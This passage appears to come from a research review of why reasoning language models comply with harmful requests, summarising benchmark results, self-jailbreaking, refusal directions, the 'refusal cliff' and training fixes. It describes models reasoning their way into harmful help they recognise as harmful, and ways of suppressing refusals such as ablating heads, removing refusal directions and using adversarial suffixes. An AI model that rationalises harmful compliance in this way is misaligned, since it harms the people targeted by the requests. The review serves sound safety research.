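$$\mathrm{SustainScore}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_{\text{succ}}}\big[J_x\big(M(x\oplus C)\big)\big]$$

where $J_x$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ means that the constraints follow the task. A model that the constraints did not disturb would score 100%.

Averaged over mathematics, questions that require combining several facts, and code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 91.4% of its successes after constraints were added, Qwen3-32B 81.1% and GLM-Z1-32B 64.9%. The loss was largest on code, where GLM-Z1-32B kept only 38.2%. Models lost successes even when they followed instructions well. In a test on mathematics with up to 16 required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before.

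Some of the loss is unrelated to constraints. As a control, Qi, Peng and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding any constraint. Six models then failed on 2.1 to 7.4% of the problems they had previously solved, which the researchers call negligible. With constraints, the same models failed on 8.7 to 13.5%. The difference, between 2.9 and 8.0 points, is a better estimate of the loss caused by the constraints themselves in mathematics, and it is clearly smaller than the drop in the headline scores. In some failures, the model had the right solution but left out a unit or broke the expected output pattern.

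The models attended more to the constraints in the failed cases than in the successful ones, particularly towards the end. Li and colleagues had found less attention to constraints where reasoning made things worse. The two results are compatible because the failures Li and colleagues studied were broken constraints, while the failures here were wrong solutions. Perhaps a model can attend too little to a constraint to obey it, or so much that it fails to solve the problem. The MathIF result would fit this explanation, since repeating the constraint made Qwen3-32B more compliant but less often correct. However, the two studies measured attention in different layers and scaled it differently, and neither shows that attention caused the failures.

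Reasoning models were not uniformly more fragile. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept 80.5% of its successes, compared with 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In code, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept 86.4% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 51.2%. In a preliminary comparison of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, those trained to imitate long traces appeared more vulnerable than those trained with reinforcement learning.

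## Compliance with harmful requests: the measurements

Most comparisons find that reasoning models comply with harmful requests more often than instruction-tuned models, or more often with thinking on than off. The measured increase ranges from under 2 to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model, the prompts and the judge.

### Two pairs of 2025 models

An early assessment came from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini and two pairs of open models. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (R1-70B for short) from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so that baseline is matched. The other pair, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, share only a base model. The table gives safety rates in per cent, so higher is safer:

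| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 → R1-70B | V3 vs R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (government and company rules) | 5,694 | 52.9 → 46.0 | 38.8 vs 51.6 | 70.1 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 377 | 27.1 → 22.3 | 14.6 vs 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Code interpreter (running malicious code) | 500 | 70.4 → 43.2 | 82.2 vs 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing (simulated conversations) | 200 | 4.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 vs 0.0 | 95.0 |

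R1-70B was less safe than its baseline on all four tests. The drops on AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test are more than seven standard errors, while the drop on MITRE is only about 1.5. Zhou and colleagues also tested both models on WildGuard, a set of prompts disguised to get past refusals, and attacks succeeded less often against R1-70B (74.56%) than against Llama 3.3 (82.11%). This result contradicts their description of the safety loss as consistent across all their tests.

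Llama 3.3 was a poor baseline because it gave harmful help on almost half of the AIR-Bench prompts. The safest of the five models was o3-mini, a reasoning model, so strong reasoning doesn't have to come with weak refusals. But OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it made o3-mini safe. R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench but less safe on the two cybersecurity tests where they differed.

The reasoning models had not become more willing to answer prompts of every kind. On the 250 harmless prompts in the XSTest test that look dangerous, R1-70B fully complied with 94.8% and Llama 3.3 with 96.8%, so R1-70B at least partly refused five more prompts.

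Zhou and colleagues also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. For AIR-Bench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, they scored the answers with two reward models trained to predict how helpful people find an answer. The reasoning models' answers scored higher, meaning that they gave more help with the harmful request. In the phishing test, where Llama 3.3 graded social-engineering skill from 0 to 5, R1-70B averaged 1.96 compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3, and R1 averaged 2.89 compared with 2.17 for V3.

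They attribute this to the reasoning models' greater ability, which is plausible. The answers were also more detailed and better structured, and a reward model may score such answers highly whether or not the content would work in practice. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a general relationship between ability and harm.

Finally, they judged the reasoning text separately from the answer. The reasoning was less safe than the answer in all eight comparisons (two models on four datasets). On the code interpreter test, R1's safety rate was 49.6% for answers and 38.9% for reasoning. On WildGuard, the rates were 33.2% and 18.9%. In some cases the model worked out harmful details, noticed the problem and then refused. In others it mentioned related but fairly general information while looking for a safer way to respond. The first kind matters more, because anyone who runs an open model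 can read its reasoning.

### Suppressing, shortening and lengthening the reasoning

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on StrongReject, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, and on 250 disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. Within the R1 family, the share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 19.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 55.3% for R1-70B and 84.7% for R1 itself.

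Results from two other models suggest that the effect of reasoning training on safety varies. QwQ-32B-Preview and Sky-T1-32B-Flash both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but QwQ responded safely to 97.1% of StrongReject prompts and Sky-T1 to 51.4%. The gap was smaller on WildJailbreak, where QwQ responded safely to 64.0% and Sky-T1 to 50.4%.

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the safety of 350 matched pairs of answers from R1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They report that it rated the Llama answer safer in 45.7% of pairs and the R1-70B answer safer in 32.3%. Because they used a safety classifier's flags to select the pairs, these figures support the direction of Zhou and colleagues' result but don't estimate how often either model complies with harmful requests.

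Then they changed how long the R1 distillations could think, without retraining them. To suppress thinking, they started the response with an empty thinking section. To shorten it, they supplied one sentence saying that the request needed little thought. To lengthen it, they made the model continue until it had tried to stop ten times or had written 10,000 thinking tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on StrongReject, with WildJailbreak in brackets:

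| Model | Default | No thinking | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2 (48.8) | 95.2 (92.8) | 71.2 (68.4) | 31.0 (61.2) |
| R1-7B | 36.4 (49.6) | 99.7 (89.2) | 94.2 (64.0) | 42.2 (52.0) |
| R1-32B | 50.5 (57.2) | 99.7 (98.8) | 99.7 (92.4) | 76.4 (58.8) |
| R1-70B | 55.3 (67.2) | 99.7 (98.8) | 99.7 (94.8) | 86.9 (73.6) |

Without thinking, the same weights produced almost no unsafe responses, so training had not erased the ability to refuse. Forcing the models to think for longer than the default also made them safer, so safety does not simply decline with length. On WildJailbreak, though, most of the gains from longer thinking are small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, Fu and colleagues had found that forced continuations made R1-1.5B worse at following constraints.

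Part of the improvement when the models skip thinking could be an artefact, because an empty thinking section leaves the judge less text to find harm in. Jiang and colleagues scored reasoning and answers separately, which allows a rough check. Across the R1 family on StrongReject, 36.5% of responses had an unsafe answer, and another 22.4% had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Removing unsafe reasoning could therefore account for only about 22 points of improvement. The six distillations improved by 57 points on average, so most of the gain must come from safer answers. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the models without thinking also refused those.

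### One model pair under two judges

Before these tests, Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic judges against human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Searching for stock refusal phrases matched the human labels on 70.2% of responses, OpenAI's moderation service on 80.5%, the HarmBench benchmark's judge on 80.9%, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 88.2%. The researchers had already dropped 88 responses that people found too ambiguous to label, so agreement on a full set would probably be lower.

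How much does the choice of judge matter? Two studies tested s1.1-32B, a model trained by trace imitation, and its matched baseline, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, used the moderation model released with BeaverTails. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, drew their own sample and used the HarmBench judge, and they also tested four smaller sets. These are the percentages of answers judged harmful:

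| Prompts | Study | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (1,000) | Huang and colleagues | 16.7 | 60.4 | 43.7 |
| BeaverTails (1,000) | Cho and colleagues | 9.9 | 50.3 | 40.4 |
| Harmful questions (100) | Cho and colleagues | 10.0 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| Controversial topics (40) | Cho and colleagues | 5.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Hate speech (178) | Cho and colleagues | 6.7 | 20.2 | 13.5 |
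| Physical safety (100) | Cho and colleagues | 16.0 | 29.0 | 13.0 |

On BeaverTails, each model's rate is 7 to 10 points lower in the second study, but the rises are compatible, differing by 3.3 points with a standard error of about 2.7. The ratios differ more, as harmful answers became 3.6 times as common in one study and 5.1 times as common in the other. The rise in points is therefore the safer figure to compare here. The judge may not explain all of the difference in rates between the studies, because the samples and the prompt format also differed.

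In this table, the choice of prompts affects the results more than the choice of judge. With the same HarmBench judge, the rise is three times as large on BeaverTails as on the hate speech or physical safety prompts.

Compliance also depends on the reasoning data. Huang and colleagues measured 29.5% for LIMO-32B, and Cho and colleagues measured 27.5% for OpenThinker-32B. Both models have the same starting model as s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues also report 50.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its starting point. According to Jiang and colleagues, however, DeepSeek started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, in which case the Instruct model isn't a matched baseline.

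### Thresholds, missing answers and system prompts

Many judges grade harm on a scale instead of answering yes or no, so researchers must choose the grade at which an answer counts as harmful. Suppose ten answers receive the grades 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The rate of harmful answers is 20% if only a 5 counts, as in the fine-tuning study by Qi and colleagues, and 40% if grades of 3 or higher count. With a strict threshold, the rate can also rise when the model refuses as often as before, because reasoning training may make answers that were already unsafe more complete and so raise some grades from 3 or 4 to 5.

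Averaging the grades doesn't avoid the problem. Cho and colleagues also used a model that scores harm from 0 to 4. It gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct an average of 1.41 on the set of harmful questions and s1.1-32B a lower average, 1.32, on hate speech. Yet the HarmBench judge found 10.0% of the Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers harmful and 20.2% of the s1.1-32B answers.

A cap on thinking or output tokens also makes safety harder to measure, because a model that is still reasoning at the limit never reaches an answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 1,200 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. The model gave a final answer to only 63.8% of them, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Across all the prompts, the unsafe rate is 11.7% if the missing answers are counted as safe and about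 48% if they are counted as unsafe. If a cap instead makes a model answer early, Jiang and colleagues' results with short thinking suggest that the model will look safer than it is in normal use.

System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request, can also change the result. Cho and colleagues omitted them to avoid suppressing harmful answers, and began every response with "Let's think step by step". Because this also prompted their instruction-tuned baseline to reason, the 40-point rise is less likely to come only from writing a chain of thought. Latif and colleagues ran their main VibeThinker comparison without a safety instruction because users of open models can't be relied on to add one. A product that includes such an instruction may refuse more often than the models did in these tests.

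### Newer open models

The gaps measured on newer open models are mostly much smaller than those for s1.1-32B, but the comparisons are also of a different kind. Many use the thinking switch in Qwen3. Latif and colleagues tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, from the year before, used 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and Llama Guard 3:

| Model | Study | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
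|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 30.9 | 41.5 |

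Thinking increased unsafe answers in every row, although Latif and colleagues' result for the 8-billion-parameter model is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0535). When they also counted unsafe reasoning, the increases they found grew to between 5.2 and 13.4 points.

Other studies found mixed effects. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made Qwen3 riskier at 0.6 and 235 billion parameters but safer at intermediate sizes. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and labelled them by a vote of four safety classifiers. Turning thinking on left the majority verdict unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Where the verdict changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while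 OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more.

Comparing a model's behaviour with thinking switched on and off measures the effect of thinking, not of reasoning training. The comparison could also understate the effect of a full chain of thought, because *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) finds that models with such a switch still partly reason when thinking is off.

Comparisons between separately trained models also give smaller gaps. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues found that 7.6% of responses from the final 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model were unsafe, compared with 3.9% from Instruct. On AILuminate the rates were 15.3% and 9.8%. The SORRY-Bench gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, at 8.9% against 3.0%. The two models had different training data and objectives, so neither is a matched baseline for the other. Latif and colleagues'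 comparison of VibeThinker-3B with Qwen2.5-3B, the model it came from, is closer to the s1.1-32B test. On 200 prompts with eight responses each, 12.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers and 16.6% of VibeThinker-3B's were unsafe.

The gap has narrowed in the published figures, partly because researchers are testing different models. Huang and colleagues chose s1.1-32B as an example of a reasoning model without later safety training, whereas the Olmo 3 models had been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Newer models also score well on the older tests, which leaves less room for a gap. Ri and colleagues used only harder sets of harmful prompts because the models they studied were already close to the best possible score on standard ones. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Thinking was safe on 84% of WildJailbreak prompts before any additional safety training, compared with 49 to 67% for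 the R1 distillations in SafeChain, though the judges and samples may differ. Progress is uneven, however. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports much higher attack success rates for Phi-4 reasoning models than for Qwen's thinking models.

Both kinds of model can be easy to misuse even when the gap between them on plainly worded requests is small. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and recorded the highest compliance rate that any style produced. For the Qwen3 models, this rate was 97.9 to 99.1% with thinking and 92.6 to 95.3% without. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those reworded in the most effective style, compared with a maximum of 58.8% for VibeThinker-3B.

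## Why models answer requests they recognise as harmful

The R1 distillations that Jiang and colleagues tested could still refuse harmful requests when they skipped the thinking. Several groups have looked for what goes wrong when such models think first. Some explanations concern what the model writes in its chain of thought, others its attention heads, single neurons or the geometry of its internal states.

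### Self-jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models produce their own arguments for complying, even when the prompt contains no jailbreak. In one example, the user asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences, which the user had never claimed, and then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and list six forms: assuming benign intent, treating the request as hypothetical, as educational or as fiction, pointing to possible good outcomes, and speculating about legal exceptions.

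One study tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongReject, with reasoning capped at 500 tokens. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the reasoning, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. The models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the prompts, compared with under 5% for the baseline chat models. GPT-5 also searched the reasoning for self-jailbreaking sentences, in which a model talks itself into complying. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that contained at least one such sentence.

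The threshold is low, since a score of 2 needs only vague guidance or one useful detail, but it was the same for the baselines. Not all the baselines are matched. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron model was compared with a chat model two steps back in its ancestry. 500 tokens is also short for models that often write thousands, so the rates could differ in normal use.

In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is partly a result of the method, because Yong and Bach instructed GPT-5 to flag a sentence only if the model clearly understood the harm. They also asked the models directly whether each prompt was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99% of the time. But all the prompts in this test were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Asking the question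 also draws attention to safety, which an ordinary request does not.

The models do not seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. s1.1 was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the excuses' common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples.

### Compliance and perceived harm inside s1.1-7B

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the idea that one direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Yong and Bach looked for two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. They extracted both from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the matched baseline of s1.1-7B, as follows:

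1. They wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts for each direction. For compliance, one prompt told the model always to help and the other always to decline. For harmfulness, one told it to classify every request as unsafe and the other as safe.
2. They combined these with 100 questions from XSTest and kept only the responses that obeyed the system prompt.
3. At each layer $l$, they averaged the hidden states over the response tokens and subtracted the average for one kind of response from the average for the other. The result is the direction $v_l$.

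To see how strongly a hidden state $h_l$ expresses compliance or perceived harm, they projected it onto the direction:

$$\text{score}_l=\frac{h_l\cdot v_l}{\|V\|}$$

where $V$ joins the directions from all layers into one long vector, so that scores from different layers are comparable. The effect of a sentence is the score after it minus the score before it, averaged over the layers.

At the last token of the prompt, the compliance score was strongly positive for s1.1-7B and strongly negative for its baseline. So training had pushed the model towards compliance before it wrote any reasoning to justify complying.

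Self-jailbreaking sentences pushed it further. To check that the sentences caused the shift, Yong and Bach stopped the model at each one and made it write the sentence again, from the same preceding text, until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. These are the average changes over 102 cases that they had checked by hand:

| Sentence | Compliance | Perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
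| Regenerated | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This is a good control because everything before the sentence is identical. The comparison shows that the excuse changes the model's internal state, but it doesn't measure whether the model then refused.

The steering test measures behaviour more directly. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, Yong and Bach added a multiple of the harmfulness direction to the hidden states, replacing $h_l$ with $h_l+\alpha v_l$. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as $\alpha$ increased. Subtracting the compliance direction also produced more refusals, but the two directions are nearly perpendicular. When the model was asked to classify a harmful request, subtracting the compliance direction made it decline the task, while subtracting the harmfulness direction made it call the request safe.

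The test does not show that low perceived harm is the usual reason for compliance, because a strong enough push might make a model refuse harmless requests too. The absolute level of perceived harm is also unreliable. In both s1.1-7B and its baseline, the StrongReject prompts appeared to register as safe when the direction was extracted from response tokens and as unsafe when it was extracted from prompt tokens. Perceived harm dropped at self-jailbreaking sentences with either direction.

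Self-jailbreaking doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. After Yong and Bach retrained the model with some safety examples added, about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. The retrained model had a lower compliance score, which suggests that self-jailbreaking leads to harmful answers mainly when a model is already inclined to comply.

### The refusal cliff

Yong and Bach found the shift towards compliance building up over the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found it at the very end. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state $h$ and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

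$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\sigma(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The probe learns $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, made up of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers from a chat dataset. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples, and they then applied it to every token of the reasoning.

In models that often gave harmful answers, including the R1 distillations with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the score of well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the model writes a fixed marker that ends its thinking. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff and found that it was steeper in deeper layers. When they cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. Safer reasoning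 models, such as Qwen3's thinking models, had little or no cliff, so it is not a general feature of reasoning models.

The high score before the cliff may not reflect an intention to refuse. The probe's training data contained only refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so the probe could have learned to detect a harmful subject. The collapse is harder to dismiss as an effect of the end-of-thinking marker, because the safer models also produce that marker and their scores do not collapse there.

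To find the cause, Yin and colleagues examined the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They tested heads one at a time by keeping a head's output at the cliff, setting the other heads in its layer to zero, and scoring the result with the probe. Most heads had little effect, but a few, mainly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off heads at a 3% threshold brought the attack success rate below 10%. For comparison, the two R1 distillations had rates of 31 to 32% on JailbreakBench, a set of plain harmful requests, and 19 to 38% on WildJailbreak.

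This intervention is stronger evidence than the probe scores because it changes the model's answers. However, the rates cover only harmful prompts, so the result would be the same if removing the heads made the model refuse everything. Yin and colleagues also warn that a head may serve other tasks, that other parts of the model can compensate for its loss, and that removing too many heads may make the output collapse.

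Text that a user adds to a request can also make attention heads fail. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings that attackers append to a request. A suffix suppressed the heads that contribute most to refusal, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Perhaps a model's own long reasoning can draw attention away from the request in the same way. Testing this would require measuring which tokens the heads at the cliff attend to.

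### The first words of the reasoning

Other evidence suggests that the start of the chain of thought matters. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models. When they held the chain of thought constant, a model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less between samples, so much of the decision depends on that text. In distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused, and the same patterns carried over between models distilled from the same teacher. Removing refusal directions made the models comply more, but less reliably than in chat models and with some loss of general ability.

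*First Token Matters* (2026) examines how the ranking of possible first words for the reasoning changes across the model's layers. In the deep layers, openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" move towards the top, while words that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", fall. But this happens whether or not the model eventually refuses, so it can't explain why the model answers some requests and refuses others.

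Reasoning traces may simply tend to begin with "Okay". Yong and Bach reproduce an example from a safety dataset that starts with "Okay" and ends in a refusal. A chat model usually commits to refusing or helping in its first words, but a reasoning model has to think first, so any early tendency to refuse must last through hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### Reasoning-induced misalignment

The studies so far examine finished models, whereas Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, investigated which part of the training makes models comply with harmful requests more often. They use "reasoning-induced misalignment" to mean a rise in harmful compliance that comes with stronger reasoning, whether from training or from switching thinking on. In four Qwen3 models, switching thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers by 6 to 15 percentage points.

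They then fine-tuned eight models on mathematics, four of them mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. In some of the data, GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the solutions to add or remove what the researchers call effort-minimising patterns: confirming a first guess without checking it, relying on familiar options, and following instructions only partly. These are the changes in the rate of harmful answers, averaged over the eight models and rounded to whole points:

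| Training data | Average change | Models with a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic without written reasoning | +1 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | +1 | 4 of 8 |
| GSM8K | +5 | 6 of 8 |
| Longer GSM8K solutions, patterns removed | +2 | 3 of 8 |
| Longer GSM8K solutions, patterns added | +15 | 8 of 8 |

In a separate control, where the models only had to copy parts of the same mathematical text, the rate changed by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for the reasoning data. So mathematical text is harmless in itself, and the last two rows suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. There are exceptions, such as Mixtral-8x7B, which became 29 points worse even with the patterns removed. The last row also describes deliberately careless reasoning and is little evidence of how common such patterns are in ordinary training data.

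To explain the rise, Yan and colleagues paired harmful requests with rewordings that made a refusal almost certain, and picked the neurons whose activity increased most in the reworded version. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons lowered both, by 2.2 and 7.3 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that safety and mathematics share neurons, so training for one disturbs the other. But neurons that react this strongly may matter for most tasks, and the comparison with random neurons does little to rule that out.

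They also built a measure of this entanglement. Let $\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}$ be how much the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests during training, and $\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}$ how much it grows on mathematics. The reciprocal activation shift is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}\,\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}+\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}}$$

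The harmonic mean of the two shifts is high only if both shifts are high. Shifts of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.4, while shifts of 0.75 and 0.05, which have the same sum, give only about 0.09.

This measure had a correlation of 0.89 with the change in harmful answers across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B saved during training on GSM8K. The correlation averaged 0.65 over four models and was 0.30 for Phi3.5-Mini. KL divergence had a lower average correlation (0.23) but a higher one for OLMo2-1B. With eight points, a correlation needs to be about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, and any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated. The measure is promising as a warning sign, but these correlations do not show that shared neurons cause the change in harmful answers.

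Yan and colleagues also found a possible reason why an empty thinking section makes models safer. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads, mostly in the lower layers, attend to the empty section when thinking is off. Removing these heads weakened the internal signal for refusal. They support refusal, unlike the deeper heads that Yin and colleagues found.

### The Safety-Direction Penalty

If the same neurons serve both purposes, switching them off can't repair one without harming the other. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, therefore worked with directions instead of neurons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 reasoning traces that contained no harmful material. The share of harmful answers to 300 of Qi and colleagues' harmful requests about doubled in both models, a rise of more than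 three standard errors.

The safety direction $\hat S_l$ is the average hidden state for refusals minus the average for compliant answers, computed on 520 harmful requests that were each paired with both. Because the requests are the same on both sides, this avoids the weakness in Yin and colleagues' probe. The reasoning direction comes from comparing correct solutions with wrong ones. The correct solutions came from reference answers and the wrong ones from the model, so this direction may partly reflect differences in style.

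The two directions pointed slightly against each other from layer 10 of 36 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 of 28 in the larger one. In the layers where training changed the response to harmful requests most, their cosine similarity averaged about −0.13, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Roughly, moving a hidden state 10 units along the reasoning direction carries it 1.3 units away from refusal. Zhu and colleagues measured how far training had actually moved it:

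$$d_l=\left(h_l^{\text{trained}}-h_l^{\text{original}}\right)\cdot\hat S_l$$

A negative $d_l$ means a move away from refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, $d_l$ was negative in every layer of interest, as the account predicts. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it was positive in some layers and negative in others, and its average was near zero.

They report that prompts with larger shifts away from refusal also had larger increases in harm, with correlations of 0.475 and 0.277. But $d_l$ is negative for a shift away from refusal, so a positive correlation between $d_l$ and the increase in harm would mean that larger shifts came with smaller increases. Their interpretation holds only if they calculated the change in harm as the original score minus the new one, and they don't say whether they did.

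Probes showed that both models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy after reasoning training. This is better evidence of recognition than the classification test, which used only harmful prompts. A second probe, used to predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether the model would refuse, did no better after reasoning training than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but no longer act on it. However, the smaller model still refused about 80% of the requests and the larger one about 75%. Training may have moved the decision into the reasoning, in which case a probe placed before the reasoning could not detect it.

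The repair adds a term to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ that punishes movement along the safety direction in a chosen set of layers $M$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}d_l^{\,2}$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ was 0.5. The training examples are still only reasoning traces, and harmful requests are needed just once, to find the direction. The results, in per cent:

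| | Original | After reasoning training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 3B | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| Harmful answers, 7B | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Responses that use thinking, 3B | 0 | 46 | 100 |
| Responses that use thinking, 7B | 0 | 60 | 18 |
| Harmful share of those responses, 3B | n/a | 42 | 10 |
| Harmful share of those responses, 7B | n/a | 39 | 42 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 3B | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
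| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 7B | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |

The penalty restored safety in both models, but in different ways. The 3-billion-parameter model reasoned about every harmful request and was much safer than before. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly stopped reasoning about harmful requests, and was as unsafe as before when it did reason. Only the smaller model's result shows that a model can reason about a harmful request and still refuse it.

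The penalty's effect depends on which layers it covers. In the smaller model, penalising layers 20 to 26 lowered the share of harmful answers only to 18.7%, because the later layers still changed. Penalising layers 19 to 32 solved this. In the larger model, penalising more layers raised the share of harmful answers to 19.3%.

Zhu and colleagues report that the failure does not always occur. When they trained Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5-14B on similar data, harmful answers became slightly or clearly less common. Qwen2.5-14B almost never used thinking after training, which may be why it stayed safe. The two models that did become less safe gained little reasoning ability, so the experiment is a weak test of the idea that better reasoning pushes a model away from refusal. A stronger test would be to check whether the two directions are less opposed in the models that stayed safe.

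### One process or several

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different stages. Training may shift the hidden states towards compliance, as in s1.1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The model can then find a justification for answering in its chain of thought, and attention heads suppress what remains of the refusal near the end. The results from Zhu and colleagues fit this sequence. Their trained models gave harmful responses 2 to 4% of the time without thinking and about 40% of the time with it, though the models may have used thinking more often on requests they were already more likely to answer. Two thirds of the harmful responses with thinking mentioned safety or ethics.

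The accounts disagree about timing. In s1.1-7B, perceived harm falls sentence by sentence, whereas in the R1 distillations the refusal score stays high until the end. Both findings could be right, since the studies used different models and measures. If the refusal score in Yin and colleagues' study reflects the request's harmful subject, it could stay high while the model moves towards compliance. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's hidden states during reasoning separated harmful from harmless requests, but not requests the model would refuse from those it would answer.

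Applying both measures to the same chains of thought would help, as would regenerating the self-jailbreaking sentences and checking whether the cliff disappears. If it does, the heads are probably passing on a decision the model made in its reasoning; otherwise, they are a separate cause.

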